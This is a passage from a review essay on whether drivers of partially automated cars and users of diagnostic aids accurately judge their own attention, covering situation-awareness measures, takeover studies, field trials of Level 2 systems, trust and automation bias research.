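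Nasser attributes the Macquarie result to drivers trusting the car and monitoring it less once they no longer have to control it, while misunderstanding what it can do. Nasser, Morrison and Wiggins (2025), in *Mental models and driver takeover in automated vehicles*, reviewed 38 studies of takeovers and grouped the findings under drivers' understanding of the system, their attention and their attitudes to it. As a worst case, Nasser points to a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The driver had held the wheel for 25 seconds during 37 minutes on Autopilot, and neither the driver nor the car responded to a truck crossing their path.

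That driver may have misjudged the car but not his own attention. Someone who believes the car can handle any truck has no reason to watch for one, and may know that they aren't watching. Teaching such a driver to judge their own attention better would not help much. It could do more for a driver who knows the car's limits but wrongly believes they are watching closely enough.

### Asking drivers and testing them

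Researchers have two main ways to assess situation awareness. They can ask people how aware they were, or they can test what people know.

The best-known questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). In its usual form, people give ten ratings from 1 to 7 after a task. Three concern how demanding the situation was, for example how complicated and changeable. Four concern the attention they had to give it, including how alert they were and how much mental capacity they had to spare. The last three concern how well they understood it. The score is

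$$SA = U - (D - S),$$

where $U$ is the total for understanding, $D$ the total for demand and $S$ the total for the supply of attention. It can run from −14 to 46.

This formula can give a higher awareness score with automation on even when it doesn't change what the driver knows. Suppose someone driving by hand rates understanding at 15, demand at 12 and supply at 18, which gives a score of 21. With automation on, the same person rates demand at 6 and leaves the other totals unchanged. The score rises to 27 only because the driver found the drive less work. If the Macquarie drivers used a scale of this kind, some of the rise in their ratings could have the same cause.

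The standard test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which goes roughly like this in a driving simulator.

1. The researcher stops the simulation at a moment the driver can't predict and blanks the screens.
2. The driver answers questions about the scene as it was. Some test perception ("Was there a car in the lane to your right?"), some comprehension ("Was the gap ahead shrinking?") and some anticipation ("Was the van about to pull out?").
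3. The researcher marks the answers against the simulator's own record.

SAGAT covers only what the researcher thought to ask. It also relies on memory, so a driver who saw the car and forgot it scores the same as one who never looked. Drivers who have sat through a few freezes may start checking the mirrors to prepare for the next one. Researchers also can't use SAGAT on a real motorway, because they can't freeze the traffic.

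Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT, compared tests and self-ratings in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*. She found that people's ratings are often a poor guide to their test scores. This is partly because people have poor self-knowledge and partly because the two methods measure different things, as the way SART scores are calculated shows.

Researchers could separate the two by asking drivers how confident they are in each answer during a freeze. Each answer is right or wrong, so the Brier score would suit these confidence ratings. A driver who was certain that the right-hand lane was empty when it held a lorry would have made a measurable error about their own awareness.

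When people rate their awareness matters as much as how the question is worded. In a simulator study for the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), people took over from the automation, drove by hand for 30 seconds and then rated their awareness. Research cited by Lu, Happee and de Winter found that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. Most drivers in the simulator study had therefore probably regained awareness before they rated it, so a high rating would be weak evidence of how aware they were when they took over.

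Even when drivers judge their awareness correctly, that judgement may not predict how well they drive. Lu and colleagues found only low to moderate correlations between measures of awareness and the accuracy of people's decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies across many kinds of work, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance.

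Published correlations of this kind can overstate the true relationship. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticise an earlier synthesis by Endsley for selecting results by statistical significance. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2 and each study has 20 people. A study then needs a correlation of about 0.44 to reach significance, so the average of the significant positive results would be more than double the true figure. This criticism doesn't automatically apply to the 2026 meta-analysis or to Endsley's comparison of ratings and tests.

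### When easy driving feels like awareness

People who feel less busy are often right to think they know more about what is going on. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose.

Driving automation breaks that link, because the drive can also feel easy when the driver has stopped watching. Drivers who have learned over years that they can take everything in when a drive feels relaxed may keep relying on that rule after it stops being true. This would explain the Macquarie ratings without assuming that drivers are vain, though the experiment didn't test it.

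Interviews with Tesla owners fit this account, since the owners reported greater awareness only with the system that made driving easier. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* counts 47 reports that drivers were more aware of the car and its surroundings with Autopilot on, and 73 that they had less work to do. For FSD Beta, a more ambitious system then in development, it lists no reports of greater awareness and 25 of a heavier workload, which it attributes to the system's unfinished state and frequent disengagements.

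Some of those owners may have been right, because a driver who doesn't have to hold the lane can choose to look further ahead and check the mirrors more often. But the interviews didn't measure awareness, so they can't show which owners used their spare capacity to watch the road and which only felt that they did.

### Deciding when to take over

When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, the person in the driver's seat has to decide that they are ready. In the British study, 97 people made that decision eight times each.

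In each trial, the simulated car drove itself along a motorway for two to four minutes. In most trials, the participant watched a film on a phone, played Tetris, read a magazine, did a puzzle, sipped water or pretended to eat popcorn. Then the car beeped and displayed a request to take control. In half the scenarios the car was approaching roadworks and the driver had to slow down, and in the others a traffic jam had cleared and the driver had to speed up. The researchers told people to take control "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so". At one of the two sites, participants had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher handed over control.

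Takeover time in this study is therefore close to a self-rating of readiness, expressed through an action. The Department for Transport found that this rating was not very good. People using a phone often took over quickly but kept using it as they began to drive. Those reading a magazine put it down more easily, and their takeover times were more consistent. After a takeover request, participants mostly looked at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked the mirrors, so many declared themselves ready without finding out what was beside or behind them.

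Slow takeovers were equally hard to interpret. The first Level 3 system approved under the British rules gives people ten seconds to respond. The participants didn't know about this limit, and some exceeded it. Of those who did, some were slow to react, while others were carefully putting things away, and even fitting the lid back on a pen took time. A person who feels unready and waits is acting sensibly on an accurate judgement, but would score worse on takeover time than someone who grabbed the wheel with a phone in the other hand.

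The instruction probably caused some of this. The study attributes people's different ideas of a safe takeover to the vague wording. Four minutes is also a short time to become absorbed in a film.

Some evidence suggests that drivers' feelings of readiness are related to how ready they actually are. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites research in which drivers who reported less spare capacity took longer to take over. Perceived spare capacity combines how demanding a driver finds the task with how capable they feel of handling the takeover. It is close to the driver's own estimate of the margin between demand and capability in Fuller's model.

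A correlation like this can arise in more than one way. The following figures are invented.

| Driver | Traffic | Rated spare capacity (out of 10) | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Light | 8 | 3 s |
| B | Light | 6 | 2 s |
| A | Dense | 5 | 5 s |
| B | Dense | 3 | 4 s |

Across the four rows, the correlation between the rating and the time is −0.50, so lower ratings go with longer times. Both drivers rate themselves lower in dense traffic, where both are slower. In the same traffic, though, driver A gives a higher readiness rating than driver B and takes a second longer. The ratings reflect how difficult the traffic is, which both drivers can see, but not which driver is slower.

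To find out whether real drivers' ratings reflect more than the traffic, researchers have to compare ratings made in the same traffic and during the same other activity. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) is suited to this comparison. Its drivers took over in nine simulated scenarios, which combined three levels of traffic with three other activities. For each takeover, the study recorded awareness and spare capacity both by questionnaire and from eye movements. It measured reaction time separately from takeover quality, which it assessed both subjectively and objectively. Researchers can therefore check directly whether drivers who thought they had taken over well had done so.

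*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* also combined freeze questions, self-ratings and measures of performance. Its 15 drivers controlled a simulated car from the console of a surgical robot, and some of the emergencies the car announced were false alarms. With 15 people, a correlation between self-rating and performance must be at least about 0.51 to be statistically significant, so the study could detect only a strong relationship between the two.

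### Attention left on the previous task

A driver can put down the phone and still be thinking about the film they were watching. *Will drivers cognitively disengage from previous tasks following scheduled takeovers?* (2026) calls this attention residue. From interviews, the researchers identified nine factors that might affect it. They then tested six of these in an experiment with scheduled takeovers, under low and high driving demand. Three reliably predicted how much residue drivers reported: their motivation in the situation, their tendency to let their mind wander while driving, and how demanding the driving was.

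The study measured residue through drivers' own reports and presents harm to later driving as a possibility. The reports are useful because a camera can't record a lingering thought about a film. But drivers can only report thoughts they notice, and people reading alone in a quiet room often didn't notice that their minds had wandered until a researcher asked.

The three predictors can be interpreted in more than one way for the same reason. Researchers normally measure a tendency to mind-wander with a questionnaire. People who watch their own thoughts closely, or who don't mind admitting to lapses, may score higher on both the questionnaire and the report of residue, regardless of how often their attention lapses. High driving demand could reduce reports of residue either by taking drivers' minds off the film or by leaving them too little attention to notice that they are still thinking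 about it. Presenting a hazard shortly after the takeover would help to distinguish these explanations, because drivers who are still thinking about the film should respond later, whether or not they report it.

### Eight examiners in a traffic jam

Some people keep watching the road even when the system allows them to stop. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, tested eight professionals who train driving examiners for the Dutch licensing authority. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen with a live view of the road. The car appeared to drive itself through real traffic jams, but a professional driver hidden behind a partition was at the controls. The researchers told participants that they did not have to watch the road while the system was on, and asked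 them to think aloud.

The examiners kept supervising anyway. They described watching the mirrors, keeping track of the space around the car and looking for the reason for each takeover request. "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work," one said. They also took control 43 times without a request, often because the car was leaving too large a gap or holding up other traffic. Video from inside the car showed only a few lapses, such as one participant briefly checking a phone.

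These drivers behaved quite differently from the participants in the British simulator, who seldom looked in their mirrors even when asked. The two studies are hard to compare directly because the British study used eye trackers, while the Dutch study relied mainly on what the examiners said. A large language model sorted the examiners' comments into themes, and a researcher checked the quotations against the recordings. The model was prompted for "human requirements during transitions of control", which would tend to bring out the examiners' views on what a driver ought to do. Nobody asked the drivers to rate their attention or tested their awareness, so the experiment can't show how accurately they judged their own attention.

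They had at least three reasons to stay alert. Watching traffic is their job, and one of them attributed his alertness to "professional deformation". Thinking aloud gave them a task that was hard to do without looking at the road. They also had little time for their attention to drift. Over about 9.7 hours of driving, they received 84 separate takeover requests and made those 43 voluntary takeovers, or one change of control roughly every four and a half minutes. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that staying attentive may take less effort under such conditions than repeatedly relaxing and refocusing.

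Even if all eight examiners had stayed attentive throughout, up to about 31% of similar examiners might not (the 95% upper limit). This estimate treats the eight as a random sample of examiners and does not apply to ordinary drivers, who one participant thought would check their mirrors less often. The eight experts can still show that a person in a Level 3 car is able to keep supervising for about an hour, and what successful supervision looks like. The researchers wanted this information to work out what a driving test should require. They point out that a Dutch test of about 30 minutes is too short to show whether a candidate can keep supervising on a long, dull drive.

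The examiners also had trouble working out what the system's requests meant about their own performance. When the car requested a takeover for no apparent reason, one wondered whether he or she had missed something, and another's first thought was "What am I doing wrong?" The experimenters issued some requests at random, so sometimes there was nothing to miss. A real system that requests help without giving a reason could likewise lead attentive drivers to doubt their own attention, or to conclude that unexplained requests never mean anything.

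Their habit of watching would still have been useful in a real Level 3 car. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds after a request to take over before they looked at the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving. A driver who takes over at the end of the ten seconds allowed in Britain could therefore still be looking at the road less than usual. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite a study in which new users of Level 2 automation reported doing more things besides driving, and feeling less uneasy about not watching closely, the longer they used it.

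## Whether misjudged attention explains poor supervision

Drivers may supervise automation badly because they overestimate their attention. According to this explanation, a driver wrongly believes they are watching closely enough, so they look away more often or for longer, notice a hazard late, and brake or steer too late to avoid it. But drivers could also look away for reasons unrelated to misjudging their attention, and those reasons call for different remedies.

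### From misjudgement to late braking

There is reasonable evidence that less attentive drivers notice hazards late. Drivers using automation in the Macquarie experiment travelled further before reacting to hazards. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites two studies in which drivers with adaptive cruise control paid less attention to the road ahead and reacted more slowly. In another study it cites, drivers reacted late in critical situations even though they did no more non-driving tasks than usual.

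Some drivers fail to intervene even when they notice a hazard in time. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) cites research in which drivers saw a hazard forming but did nothing because they wrongly believed the car could handle it. A better estimate of their own attention would not have helped those drivers, because they were already attentive enough.

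Researchers have hardly tested whether misjudging attention makes people look away. Horrey and colleagues suggest that drivers may take up distracting activities because they don't realise that their driving suffers. Testing this would require each driver's estimate of their own attention, a measurement of that attention, and a record of what the driver did afterwards.

If a study measures drivers' overestimates of their attention and their time looking away on the same drive, the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose two drivers both say they watched the road 90% of the time, when one watched it for 60% and the other for 85%. The first driver overestimated by more and looked away more, but only because the same measurement determines both figures. To test whether overestimating leads to looking away, a researcher would have to measure the overestimate on one drive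 and looking away on a later one, and compare drivers who were equally inattentive on the first. None of the field studies below did this.

### Three other explanations

Drivers who trust the car too much may know that they aren't watching the road but see no need to. Others knowingly take a risk, such as glancing at the navigation screen because they are about to miss an exit. Some want to watch the road but can't sustain their attention.

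Psychologists call this last problem a vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people are also bad at driving tasks that require sustained attention. People may notice the decline without being able to stop it. The drivers on Baldwin's empty simulated highway often knew their minds had wandered but still had not returned to the task.

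| Explanation | What the driver thinks | What should predict poor supervision | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged attention | "I'm watching closely enough" | The gap between estimated and measured attention | Accurate feedback about attention |
| Too much trust | "The car can handle it" | Trust in the system | Learning the system's limits |
| Accepted risk | "It's risky, but worth it" | How much the driver wants to do the other activity, and how much risk they tolerate | Penalties, or blocking the activity |
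| Failing vigilance | "I'm trying to watch, but I keep drifting off" | Time spent monitoring | Breaks, or a more active role |

More than one explanation can apply to the same driver. Someone might trust the car too much one day and, the next day, send a message despite knowing it is not worth the risk.

### Four weeks with Pilot Assist

In a four-week trial published in 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, studied how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. Volunteers were more likely to do something that took their eyes and hands off driving when they used Pilot Assist in the second half of the trial than when they used it in the first half or drove by hand.

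Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, applied the same analysis to three groups of nine or ten drivers. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In two of the groups, the odds of either behavior with Pilot Assist were higher in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group's levels of distraction and hands-free driving were high from the start.

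Failing vigilance alone doesn't easily explain a rise over weeks, because a driver who tires of monitoring on one trip should start the next one fresh. Growing trust could explain it, since every uneventful trip is evidence that the car can cope, but misjudged attention fits equally well, since every uneventful glance away also seems to show that the driver can look away safely. The trial can't separate these explanations because the researchers compared drivers' behaviour between periods, not their estimates of their own attention.

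The third group's behaviour is a problem for any account in which drivers gradually learn to look away. Reagan and colleagues did not expect it and suggest that these drivers may have spent more time on roads where the system works well. The group had nine people, so a few who already had bad habits could also have produced the result.

### What owners do and what they think is safe

In 2021, Mueller and colleagues surveyed about 600 American owners who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems, roughly 200 for each system. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions, while Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot required hands on the wheel. 53% of Super Cruise owners, 42% of Autopilot owners and 12% of ProPILOT Assist owners were comfortable letting the car drive itself while they weren't watching the road.

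IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes these drivers as comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, which is somewhat broader than what most of them said. Among the Super Cruise owners who were comfortable not watching, 95% said they were comfortable doing so in free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads, and only 10% in heavy stop-and-go traffic. Many therefore recognised that the system had limits, but wrongly thought it needed no supervision within them.

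The same survey can help distinguish trusting the system too much from knowingly accepting a risk. Owners reported which activities they did at least sometimes and which they considered safe, with the system on and with it off. The answers for texting follow.

| System | Text with it on | Call this safe | Text with it off | Call this safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise | 49% | 60% | 14% | 2% |
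| ProPILOT Assist | 19% | 14% | 10% | 2% |
| Autopilot | 44% | 32% | 18% | 3% |

If 18% of Autopilot owners text while driving unassisted and only 3% call it safe, at least 15% text without calling it safe. So at least five in six of those who text seem to accept the risk knowingly. With Autopilot on, at least 12% of owners text without calling it safe, or about a quarter of those who text. Among Super Cruise owners, more call texting safe than do it, so everyone who texts could believe it is safe.

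Accepted risk therefore explains most of the texting without automation, and at least some of it with Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist. Automation seems to change what drivers believe, which favours the trust explanation. But a driver who calls texting safe could mean either that the car will handle the driving or that they can text and still watch the road well enough. More than half (56%) of the Super Cruise owners said they could text better with the system on, which is partly a judgement about themselves. Answers to the question about not watching the road at all are clearer evidence of trust, because someone who is comfortable not watching isn't relying on their own attention.

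The differences between the systems are harder to interpret. IIHS suggests that Super Cruise's hands-free advertisements and the name "Autopilot" contributed to owners' misconceptions. But the owners also differed in age, with a quarter of the Autopilot owners under 35, compared with 4% of the Super Cruise owners. Interviewers reached 90% of the Super Cruise owners by phone but only a third of the Autopilot owners, who mostly answered online. People may admit to different things by phone than online.

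Seeing the system fail did not eliminate drivers' trust. Of the Autopilot owners, 48% said their car had done something unexpected that forced them to intervene, about twice the share for the other two systems, yet many were still comfortable not watching.

When drivers recalled the latest such surprise, only 9% to 16% said they had been doing something that took their eyes off the road. These figures may understate how much looking away matters, because the question covers only surprises that drivers noticed and survived, which attentive drivers are the most likely to report. A driver who was looking at a phone while the car drifted over a line and back may not have noticed anything to report.

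### Six to eight weeks on real roads

The University of Utah study by Strayer and colleagues, done for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, combined measurements, video and self-ratings. Its 30 drivers had never used a Level 2 system. They drove a Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo or Nissan, both by hand and with the automation on, on two interstate highways, one straight and busy and the other winding through mountains. They then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

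During the tests, a device taped to the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button in response. The idea is that drivers respond more slowly when driving takes up more of their attention. Response times averaged 354 milliseconds in a parked car and 450 on the road.

| Road and mode | First session | After 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight highway, by hand | 431 ms | 419 ms |
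| Straight highway, Level 2 | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| Mountain highway, by hand | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| Mountain highway, Level 2 | 483 ms | 479 ms |

In the first session, drivers responded 45 to 48 milliseconds more slowly with the automation on. Strayer and colleagues conclude that drivers may have paid more attention to driving when the car was helping them, the opposite of what critics of automation feared. After the weeks of commuting, the difference had shrunk from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straight highway but had barely changed on the mountain highway. Drivers seem to have relaxed where the driving was easy, but by this measure they were still paying more attention with the automation on than when driving by hand.

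That conclusion depends on why drivers respond slowly. Drivers who are concentrating on the road respond slowly to a buzz on the arm, but daydreaming drivers might too. Baldwin's drivers had weaker brain responses to a tone when their minds were wandering. Learning to use an unfamiliar system could also slow responses. Faster responses after several weeks could therefore mean that drivers had become better at supervising, not that they were supervising less. Brain recordings showed no significant difference between driving by hand and using the automation.

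A researcher also sat in the car during the tests, which would discourage drivers from reaching for a phone. The video from the commutes avoids that problem, although drivers knew the cameras were there. They used the automation more than 70% of the time, and those who received warnings received them more often as the weeks went by. Strayer and colleagues see this as a sign that drivers had relaxed their monitoring. However, only the Cadillac warned drivers for looking away, and only one of the 30 drove it. The other cars warned drivers for not applying enough force to the steering wheel, so the rise mostly reflects what people did with their hands.

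Drivers also did more things besides driving as the weeks passed, including texting. The researchers had told them to leave the automation off on one day each week, and the increase appeared on those days too. Texting was more common with the automation on than when drivers chose to drive by hand, but not significantly more common than on the days when they had to do so. This is probably because drivers switched the system off when traffic or weather made driving harder, and also texted less then. Reagan's comparison with manual driving could have the same weakness if the Volvo drivers chose when to use Pilot Assist.

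The video gives little support to the vigilance explanation. Drivers showed no more signs of fatigue with the automation on than on days without it. But the study accepted drivers with round-trip commutes as short as 40 minutes, so some drives may have lasted about 20 minutes, and Mackworth's observers began to miss more signals only after half an hour.

### Feeling more focused over time

The Utah drivers also rated their own attention, so this study comes closest to a field test of misjudged attention. Every two weeks, they rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the 20 who completed all four surveys, agreement that they stayed fully focused on the road and on safe driving while using the automation rose from 3.90 to 4.10. Agreement that they did more activities unrelated to driving while using it also rose, from 2.60 to 3.25. Both trends were statistically significant.

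Drivers felt more focused in the same weeks that they received more warnings and did more things besides driving. This is consistent with misjudged attention, but the evidence is weak. Drivers reported the extra activities themselves, so they knew about them and may have felt they could handle them. Their ratings of their own focus also rose by only a fifth of a point. Most importantly, these are group trends. If the drivers who felt most focused were not the ones who got more warnings, the trends could have arisen without anyone misjudging their attention.

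Trust increased too, from 3.25 to 3.75, which fits the idea that drivers relax as they come to trust the car. But drivers who trusted automated systems more before the study were no more likely to report afterwards that their minds wandered (a correlation of 0.00) or that they did other things at the wheel (0.07). With 30 people, a correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.36. The drivers had also never used a Level 2 system when they gave the first rating, so that rating may be a poor measure of how much they trusted the car a month later.

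*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites research in which drivers who trusted automated vehicles more tended to watch the road less. In *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), 16 drivers on a public highway made similar mistakes with both of the displays tested, and the researchers traced many of these mistakes to what the drivers already believed about the system.

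Trust does not always lead to neglect, however. According to *On road trust and perceived risk in level 2 automation*, drivers rated their trust in the automation at 65.4% but accepted that they had to monitor it, and overruled the lane centring about three times a minute. Trust ratings may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) found that drivers' ratings did not agree with a behavioural measure of trust based on where they held their hands.

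### Trust against self-confidence

How much people trust a machine may matter less than how that trust compares with their trust in themselves. Lee (1992) tested this in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* and published the work as a paper with Neville Moray two years later. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could leave each of three controllers on automatic or operate it by hand. They rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant themselves.

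The idea is that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the job by hand. Someone who rates their trust at 7 out of 10 and their self-confidence at 5 would leave the controller on automatic, but would take over if a fault lowered their trust to 4. Lee's statistical model combined the two ratings with each person's general leaning towards or away from automation, and accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. In another of the experiments, people checked the automation more often when they distrusted it.

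The comparison predicts when a driver will switch a Level 2 system on, but supervision involves another kind of self-confidence. Drivers who are confident in their driving have a reason to switch the system off and drive, while drivers who are confident in their monitoring have a reason to leave it on and glance at a phone, because they expect to notice any problem in time. The two kinds of confidence could have opposite effects on safety, and a questionnaire about driving skill alone would not measure the kind that matters for supervision.

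*The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) examines how drivers' confidence in their own monitoring relates to their moment-to-moment trust in the car. Ratings of both could help distinguish a driver who thinks "the car can handle it" from one who thinks "I'll notice if it can't". To show that the second driver is wrong, a researcher would also have to measure how well that driver monitors, for example by staging small failures and recording how many the driver catches.

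### Whether accurate drivers would still take the risk

Horrey and colleagues end their study of phone use by asking whether drivers would still do other tasks at the wheel if they judged their own distraction perfectly. If they would, the problem is how much risk drivers tolerate.

Some evidence suggests that many drivers would still drive distracted or drowsy even if they judged their attention accurately. Most of the owners who texted without automation did not call it safe, and most drivers in Gaspar and Carney's simulator who said they were fighting sleep drove past the rest area. In a closed-track experiment, 20 drivers who knew the route could choose when to read an email, make a call or pick something up from the floor, as long as they finished by a set point. They did not save these tasks for the easy sections. When a trial began with the car parked on the shoulder, drivers pulled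 away before starting the task 60% of the time, and another 25% of the time they started it while parked but drove off before finishing.

These drivers were not perfectly calibrated, though. Someone can believe that texting while driving is dangerous and still underestimate how late they will brake during a particular message. The drivers on the track made about one driving error for every five tasks. If they had known that in advance, some might have stayed on the shoulder, while others might have accepted that error rate because they could hit only traffic cones.

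## How well people judge their checking of advisory systems

Checking a computer's advice involves separate actions, such as opening a chart, clicking on a gauge or looking back at a scan. A computer can log each action, and a researcher can compare the log with the person's own account of what they checked. Watching a Level 2 car is continuous, so it is hard to say afterwards how much of it a driver did.

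Few studies seem to have compared how much people check an advisory system with how much they think they check it. The closest one had 88 engineering students look after a simulated spacecraft, but its evidence on self-judgement comes mostly from the 11 students who followed bad advice. Other researchers have measured how much people checked, how useful they found the advice or how well they thought they had scored, none of which shows how attentive people thought they were.

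### Checking too little and following too readily

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on over-reliance in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that automation complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A typical case is a pilot who relies on the autopilot so much that they stop checking it.

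The psychologists Mosier and Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in 1996, describing it as people using a decision aid's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. A radiologist, for example, might miss a tumour that the software left unmarked. It can also lead to a commission error, in which a person follows wrong advice, such as sending a patient for a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow.

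Automation complacency (monitoring too little) and automation bias (following advice too readily) overlap, because someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis without checking it has done both. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are affected too, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so a radiologist who knows about the bias may still fall into it. Experts may not notice how little they are checking, or they may notice and think it doesn't matter.

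In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied what happens when an aid fails for the first time after working correctly for a long time. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more than missing advice did. Missing advice may prompt people to work out the answer themselves, which they have less reason to do when the aid has already given them one.

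### What students checked on a simulated spacecraft

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran its experiments on a simulated life support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within range until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, and a decision aid called AFIRA offers a diagnosis and a repair. The person can accept the diagnosis or first check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Each of these is hidden until the person clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds, so every check is logged. People also have to record a reading every minute and click on an icon that appears at random, which gives them a reason to hurry.

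Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether students check more after they have seen the aid fail. They warned all 24 students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training. The students then handled 14 faults over 100 minutes. The aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th. One student did not follow the procedure, which left 23 in the analysis.

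| Measure | Saw the aid miss faults in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |

Students who had only been warned did much better the second time, so they seem to have learned from a single failure what they had not learned from the warning. But seeing the aid miss faults did not make students check its diagnoses more closely. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups.

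An earlier experiment by the same researchers had the reverse result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was reporting no problem. People apparently learn to distrust the specific function that failed. If a general feeling of "I'm not paying enough attention" had guided the students, one kind of failure should have made them more careful about both functions.

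The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. How thoroughly students checked therefore predicted who would accept the wrong diagnosis, even though it had made no difference while the aid was right. Students who checked too little still made nine correct repairs in a row, so they couldn't learn from the results that they needed to check more, much like a driver who looks away and finds the car still in its lane.

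The researchers counted a student as fully careful only if they opened every relevant reading, which is a strict standard. Accepting a wrong diagnosis in the simulation wastes at least one 60-second repair. If a full check took 10 seconds (an invented figure), checking would save time on average only if the aid were wrong more than once in six diagnoses:

$$p \times 60 > 10, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{6},$$

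where $p$ is the chance that a diagnosis is wrong. A student who had seen nothing but correct diagnoses could reasonably decide not to bother. A real crew's air supply is worth more than a minute of somebody's time, of course, and the researchers had told the students to check. But a student who skips a check on purpose may know exactly how little they checked. The log looks the same as for a student who believes they checked properly, and only the student's own account can tell the two apart.

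### What the students thought they had seen

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, did ask for such an account. Their 88 students trained for about four hours and then had to show that they could find faults without the aid. In the experiment, the aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. Half of the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

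At the end, 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, far fewer than in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. The test of manual skill may be part of the reason. Nine of them were among the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, and two were among the 44 who had. Reichenbach and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.03), but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.05.

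Students' ratings of their trust did not reliably indicate how closely they were checking. Among those who received 20 correct diagnoses, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took most of the session to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They opened 97% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 92% for students who had not seen an early failure.

As soon as a student accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to each other. They then compared the answers with the log.

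Six of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other five had opened them all and so had enough information to see that the aid was wrong. Four of these five could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower, and the fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although he had opened both, according to the log. The fifth correctly reported the readings that contradicted the diagnosis but could not clearly explain why he had accepted it anyway. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

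Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students kept checking the readings but had stopped taking in what they meant. If asked how thoroughly they had checked, those four students could truthfully have said that they looked at everything, and the click log would have matched their answer. A click log has the same weakness as a camera pointed at a driver's eyes, because both record where people looked but not what they took in.

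Memory is another possible explanation. The students answered after accepting the diagnosis, so some may have seen the low nitrogen flow and then misremembered it as fitting that decision. There were also only five of them, so even if they were a random sample, the true share of such students who misreport what they saw could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

The six students who skipped readings would be at least as interesting, because their answers could show whether they knew they had skipped any. The questionnaire covered this, but Reichenbach and colleagues published no separate results for them.

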